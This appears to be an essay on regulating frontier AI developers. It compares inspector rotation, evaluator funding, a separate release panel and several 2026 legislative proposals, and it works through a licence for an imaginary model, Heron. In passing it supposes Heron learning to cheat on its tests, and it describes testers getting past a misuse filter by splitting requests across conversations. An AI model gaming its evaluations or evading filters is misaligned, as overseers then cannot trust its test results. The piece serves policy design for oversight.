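Regulators traditionally rotate inspectors to limit friendships between them and the companies they inspect. Some evidence on rotation comes from state-chartered banks, which state and federal examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) compared the examiners at the same banks and found that federal ones lowered a bank's rating about twice as often. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. Bringing in a second set of examiners clearly affected the ratings, although the researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

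This supports alternating between agencies more than rotating individuals within one. Rotation also loses knowledge. Silicon Valley Bank moved to a new supervisory team in 2021 as it grew, and the team issued its first ratings only in August 2022, seven months before the bank failed. An AI developer might release several models during a delay like that. Staggering terms so that one team member leaves every six months would help, because someone would always remember what the company promised.

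The evidence for outside funding is much better because it comes from an experiment. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors usually reported figures just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors at random to some of the factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and send other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

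The experiment combined several changes, so nobody knows how much the funding achieved by itself. The repeat measurements probably mattered a good deal, and they are easier to make at a chimney than in a model that may recognise a test. Still, the study tested nearly the opposite of what AI companies do now. Anthropic selected its own evaluators and pays one of them, Accenture, though it rightly says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Who chooses the evaluator may matter as much as who pays it. Hirtle and colleagues cite a finding that banks that switch between state and national charters typically get a better rating from their new supervisor.

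There is less direct evidence on publication rights. In a survey of research on bank supervision, Hirtle and Kovner conclude that disclosure informs investors but that its effects are hard to separate from those of other rule changes. Publication should help most when an evaluator depends on the company for information, because outside experts can notice what the evaluator missed. It helps little if the company controls what those experts see. METR's right to object publicly to a redaction is therefore useful even if METR seldom exercises it, because Anthropic has to expect that it might.

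ProMarket published a proposal to check agencies' decisions regularly against a capture index, but the article notes that there are no agreed measures for such an index and too few unbiased people to apply them. A simpler version for AI would be to publish how often a regulator's managers overrule its technical staff in a company's favour. That figure would have been informative at both the FAA and the FDA.

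The last remedy is to separate the officials who advise a company from those who decide. I know of no experiment that has tested it.

 

The Aduhelm case indirectly suggests that separating reviewers from the staff who work with a developer is of little use unless the reviewers have the final word. The FDA's statisticians worked in a different office from the officials who led the work with Biogen, and they reached a different conclusion from the same data. But the statisticians could only object, and the officials prevailed.

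A second team, separate from the supervisors, could also be hard to staff in AI, because few people can judge a frontier model and a regulator may struggle to fill even one team. An agency could begin with a panel of three to five people who have had no dealings with the developer. The panel would decide only the most important questions, such as whether a model may be released outside the company. The supervisors would give the panel their evidence and a written recommendation, and the panel would publish its reasons whenever it disagreed with them.

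## Designs that combine supervision with a release decision

In a combined design, a regulator's supervisors work closely with developers, but a separate panel decides whether a model can be released. Supporters of this design accept that tests of a finished model miss too much and that officials who have spent a year with a developer are poor judges of its work.

### What each body contributes

The supervisors of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, are already overseeing its development in March, when a checkpoint turns out to be unexpectedly good at hacking. They can ask the company to keep logs that it would otherwise delete. The panel doesn't examine Heron until September, but it has no friendships to protect or earlier advice to defend. If the logs show that Heron learned to cheat on its tests, the supervisors can tell the panel, which can refuse the release.

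A separate release panel helps only if it does some checking of its own. Suppose the supervisors and the panel each miss a serious fault 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the fault only 9 per cent of the time. If the panel only reads the supervisors' summary, it will miss nearly everything they missed, so both will miss the fault close to 30 per cent of the time. The panel therefore needs its own testers, or at least the right to order more tests.

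American nuclear regulation already works roughly like this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at power plants, while officials elsewhere decide on licences and shutdowns. In late 2001, headquarters staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut the reactor by the end of December. The owner wanted more time, and the agency let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

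The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. Inspectors at the plant had also known about acid deposits and had not pursued them. They failed to pass on important information, and officials away from the plant still gave way to the company. Dividing the work this way doesn't guarantee good information or independence, though the case doesn't show that the arrangement is worse than the alternatives.

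### Objections from both sides

Supporters of a gate worry that supervisors' early approvals will bind the later release decision. Suppose the supervisors approve Heron's test plan in March, and the company spends $200 million on training and tests that rely on it. If the panel rejects the plan in September, the company will say that it followed official advice, and a court may agree. The panel could treat the advice as non-binding, as European drug regulators do, but then the company can rely on it less. A better compromise is for the panel itself to approve the plan in March and depart from it later only if new evidence appears.

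The panel may also end up using tests that the industry helped write. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, would have the government develop its evaluation methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge. She adds that the government could acquire the access and staff to evaluate models on its own, so developing the methods jointly is a choice made for speed.

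People who favour supervision worry that engineers will be less candid during development if a panel can later veto the release. An odd result that an engineer mentions informally may end up in the panel's file. Lawmakers could promise not to fine a company for a near miss that it reports promptly, much as the FAA offers leniency to airline employees. But the panel would still have to refuse the release if the hazard remained, so some engineers would keep quiet.

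Two bodies also cost more than one. Twenty supervisors at each of six companies, plus 30 people to run the panel and its tests, would make a staff of 150. At $400,000 each, they would cost $60 million a year, which a government can easily afford. Finding qualified people will be much harder than funding them, so a new agency would have to start with the riskiest activities at a few companies.

### Amodei's five principles

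Dario Amodei's latest proposal comes close to a combined design. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
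3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
4. Companies would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. An agency would stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities.

Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that the government's power to block training, combined with the capability thresholds, would amount to something close to a licence to train. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions like the one that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June.

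This is much stronger than what Anthropic sought a few weeks earlier. In October the company confirmed that it had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. An agency applying Amodei's thresholds could act before the danger was imminent.

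The proposed wait before a model helps build its successor is new. It would give evaluators time to find a fault before the model could pass it on, for example by writing flawed training code. The wait would slow progress less than it might seem to, so it is more useful for inspection than for delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to a forecast of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by about five weeks, because researchers carried on with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. These figures depend on a speculative forecast, but the reason behind them is sound.

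Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company has also postponed pretraining of its next models from November to January at the earliest and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

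These steps set Anthropic back in a close race, which makes them more credible than a statement of principle. But Anthropic alone decides how long they last and whether its filters have improved enough. METR's staff could report whether the company keeps to the 14 days, though nobody outside the company could force it to.

### An industry regulator and private certifiers

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers fund FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary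 at first and later a condition of release in the United States. The White House was reviewing a similar plan that month.

An industry body could pay better salaries than a government agency and hire faster. FINRA's record is mixed. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that it had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud years earlier but had failed to uncover it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, had suspected Stanford even earlier and had also been slow to act, so the case is not clear evidence against industry funding.

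The three authors at the Council on Foreign Relations, two of them former government AI officials, compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for ratings of their securities before the 2008 crisis. They would separate writing safety standards from testing and from building the test equipment, and let no AI company's money influence the standards. This would help with independence, but a 30-day review still leaves out most of development, so the plan is closer to an ordinary release decision than to a combined design.

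*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify that a developer met a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Several certifiers would compete so that the government could see which methods worked.

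Suppose certification costs Heron's developer $15 million a year. The developer will join if it expects to lose $40 million a year in lawsuits over misuse. If courts rarely blame developers for what customers do, the protection may be worth only $5 million, and the developer will stay out. The bargain therefore works best where liability law is already strong, but it also weakens that law. If a certifier overlooks a weak filter, the victims of an attack can no longer recover damages from the developer for that flaw.

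Ball would have the certifiers examine a company's practices as a whole, because models change almost weekly. This approach fits supervision well, although the FDA learned from its Pre-Cert pilot that judging a company can't replace testing its products. Competing certifiers would also be tempted to go easy on customers who could leave. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the government would have to be willing to shut down a lenient certifier that the largest companies preferred.

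Amodei takes the opposite view on liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that compliance with AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and agrees. This seems right for the most serious harms, because the threat of damages gives a developer a reason to fix faults that no official has noticed.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious frontier AI bills put forward by members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

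The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a combined design. Its sponsors announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) and have since published a draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. The Commerce Secretary could then block a model, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of its research. But the evaluators and the Secretary would belong to the same department, so their separation would depend on how the department organised itself.

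The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a licence before release and leave the testing to independent organisations. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organisations but has no binding federal safety standards, so a company that the government blocked under it might have as little idea of what would satisfy officials as Anthropic had in June. In a coalition letter (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Senate leaders for government-set standards and compulsory independent audits.

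| Proposal | Who follows development | Who decides on release | Main powers | Does permission expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Embedded outside evaluators | Government | Block releases and training runs, impose a wait | No expiry reported |
| FINRA-style body | Nobody until the 30-day review | The company at first, later subject to the review | Test models before release | No expiry reported |
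| Ball's private governance | A private certifier | The company | Certify, which brings protection from some lawsuits | No permission needed |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Set standards, block models, limit the pace of improvement | No expiry reported |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations test models | New regulator in the Commerce Department | License each release | No expiry reported |
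| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations test models | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Block dangerous models | No expiry reported |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. All three bills will have to be reintroduced when a new Congress meets in January.

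Public accounts of these proposals describe in some detail who may stop a model. They cover in much less detail what happens when a company fails to deliver evidence it promised, although such failures are the best-documented weakness of provisional approval for drugs.

### Ways to make companies deliver the evidence

When a permission expires after a set period, the company has to ask for more time, and officials don't have to build a case for withdrawing it. Europe has used expiry dates for conditionally approved drugs, with the mixed results described earlier. Regulators renewed the approvals routinely for years, then refused a few. An expiry date puts pressure on a company only if the regulator can finish its own work on time. The European Union's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the scientific review was late, so the European Commission extended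 the approval for a year before renewing it for ten.

Starting the study before release is the design feature best supported by evidence from drug regulation. Cancer uses of drugs reached regular approval much sooner when a trial was already running. For AI, starting early would also let a hospital join a controlled study before it comes to depend on the model.

Staged access limits harm while evidence accumulates. OpenAI used it in 2019 for the language model GPT-2, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. It reported no strong evidence of misuse, so nobody learned whether it would have stopped the release if it had found such evidence. It could not have withdrawn the earlier versions, because it had published their weights.

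California's permits for driverless cars are a better test. In August 2023 the state let Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her about six metres. The state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later but still let it test cars with a safety driver. Officials could act quickly partly because they had a milder option than banning the company. But moving a company back a stage depends on learning what went wrong, and officials accused Cruise of holding back video of the dragging. Cruise denied this, though it later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators.

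A bond gives a company something to lose if it breaks its promise. Oil companies post bonds before they drill on American federal land, and the government can use the money to clean up any wells they abandon. The bonds have often been far too small. The Government Accountability Office found that in 2018 they averaged about $2,100 per well, while cleaning up a well cost between $20,000 and $145,000. The government set the minimum bond for a single lease in 1960 and did not raise it until 2024. A bond to make an AI company deliver a promised study on time would have to exceed what the company earns by being late, and officials would have to recalculate it as sales grew.

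Officials and companies can also agree beforehand on what would trigger a withdrawal. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency let Bayer sell the insecticide flubendiamide on the condition that Bayer would request cancellation within a week if the agency later found unreasonable harm to the environment. The agency made that finding in January 2016 because the chemical was building up in water and threatening small animals that lived there. Bayer refused to request cancellation and called the condition unlawful, but the agency's appeals board upheld the cancellation in July. The process took six months instead of a week, which was still much faster than the two and a half years it took to end Makena's approval after the FDA moved to withdraw it.

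A trigger is useful only if someone can switch the model off. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced in July, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A licence also needs milder triggers for faults well short of an emergency.

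### A 12-month licence for Heron

Suppose a panel of this kind considers Heron in September. Its testers have found that Heron gives no real help with biological weapons, which the panel wanted to know before release because a mistake could be catastrophic. One doubt remains. Heron can save a skilled criminal some time in writing attack software, and nobody knows how well its filter will stop such requests once thousands of people are trying. The panel accepts that uncertainty for a year, from 1 October to 30 September, on these conditions:

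- For three months, only 300 customers whose identity the company has checked may use Heron. After that anyone may, but Heron may not run programs unattended without a separate approval.
- Testers whom the agency assigns begin a study in September, before release. They will try 2,000 new attacks on the filter and report by 31 March. The filter passes if no more than 12 succeed.
- The company deposits $150 million and loses $25 million for each month, or part of a month, that the report is late.
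- If the filter fails, or the report is more than 60 days late, access shrinks to the checked customers within a week.
- The licence ends on 30 September unless the panel renews it. If the company has done its part and the panel is late, the checked customers keep their access.

The pass mark is strict enough that a filter that lets through 1 per cent of attacks is unlikely to pass by luck. Such a filter would fail 20 times in 2,000 on average and would have less than a 4 per cent chance of failing 12 times or fewer. The bond is set so that each month of delay costs Heron more than its monthly profit, which the panel expects to reach $20 million. The deposit covers the six months between the deadline and the end of the licence.

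In January the company moves the engineers who were helping the testers to its next model. By 31 March the testers have tried only 1,100 attacks, and five have succeeded. The company asks for four more months and points out that the filter is stopping more than 99.5 per cent of attacks. The supervisors, who know the engineers and trust them, recommend the extension. The panel can't grant it, because the licence gives it no power to extend the deadline. The company loses $25 million on 1 April and another $25 million on 1 May.

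It moves the engineers back, and the testers finish on 20 May. They have now succeeded 31 times, including 26 times in the last 900 attacks, after learning to split one request across several conversations. The filter has failed, so by 27 May only the checked customers can use Heron. They include the hospital that uses Heron to check prescriptions, so the hospital's tool keeps working.

The company builds a new filter, and in July the testers try 2,000 more attacks. This time the filter passes only if no more than 10 succeed, because a second attempt gives a bad filter another chance to pass by luck. The stricter limit keeps the chance of a bad filter passing on either attempt at about 5 per cent. Eight attacks succeed, and the panel reopens general access on 1 August. In September the panel renews the licence for another year and requires the company to finish a study of the new filter,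 even if it replaces Heron in the meantime.

With the extension, the public would have kept using a weak filter until the end of July, and the panel would have had a respectable reason to allow it because the early results looked good. The fixed deadline worked because it left the panel nothing to negotiate. A fixed deadline would be a poor rule if the testers had caused the delay, so the licence should extend the deadline by any time the agency loses.

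The company could still go to court in May. A dispute as long as Bayer's would use up half of the 12 months, so the law would have to let the restriction take effect while a judge hears the case.
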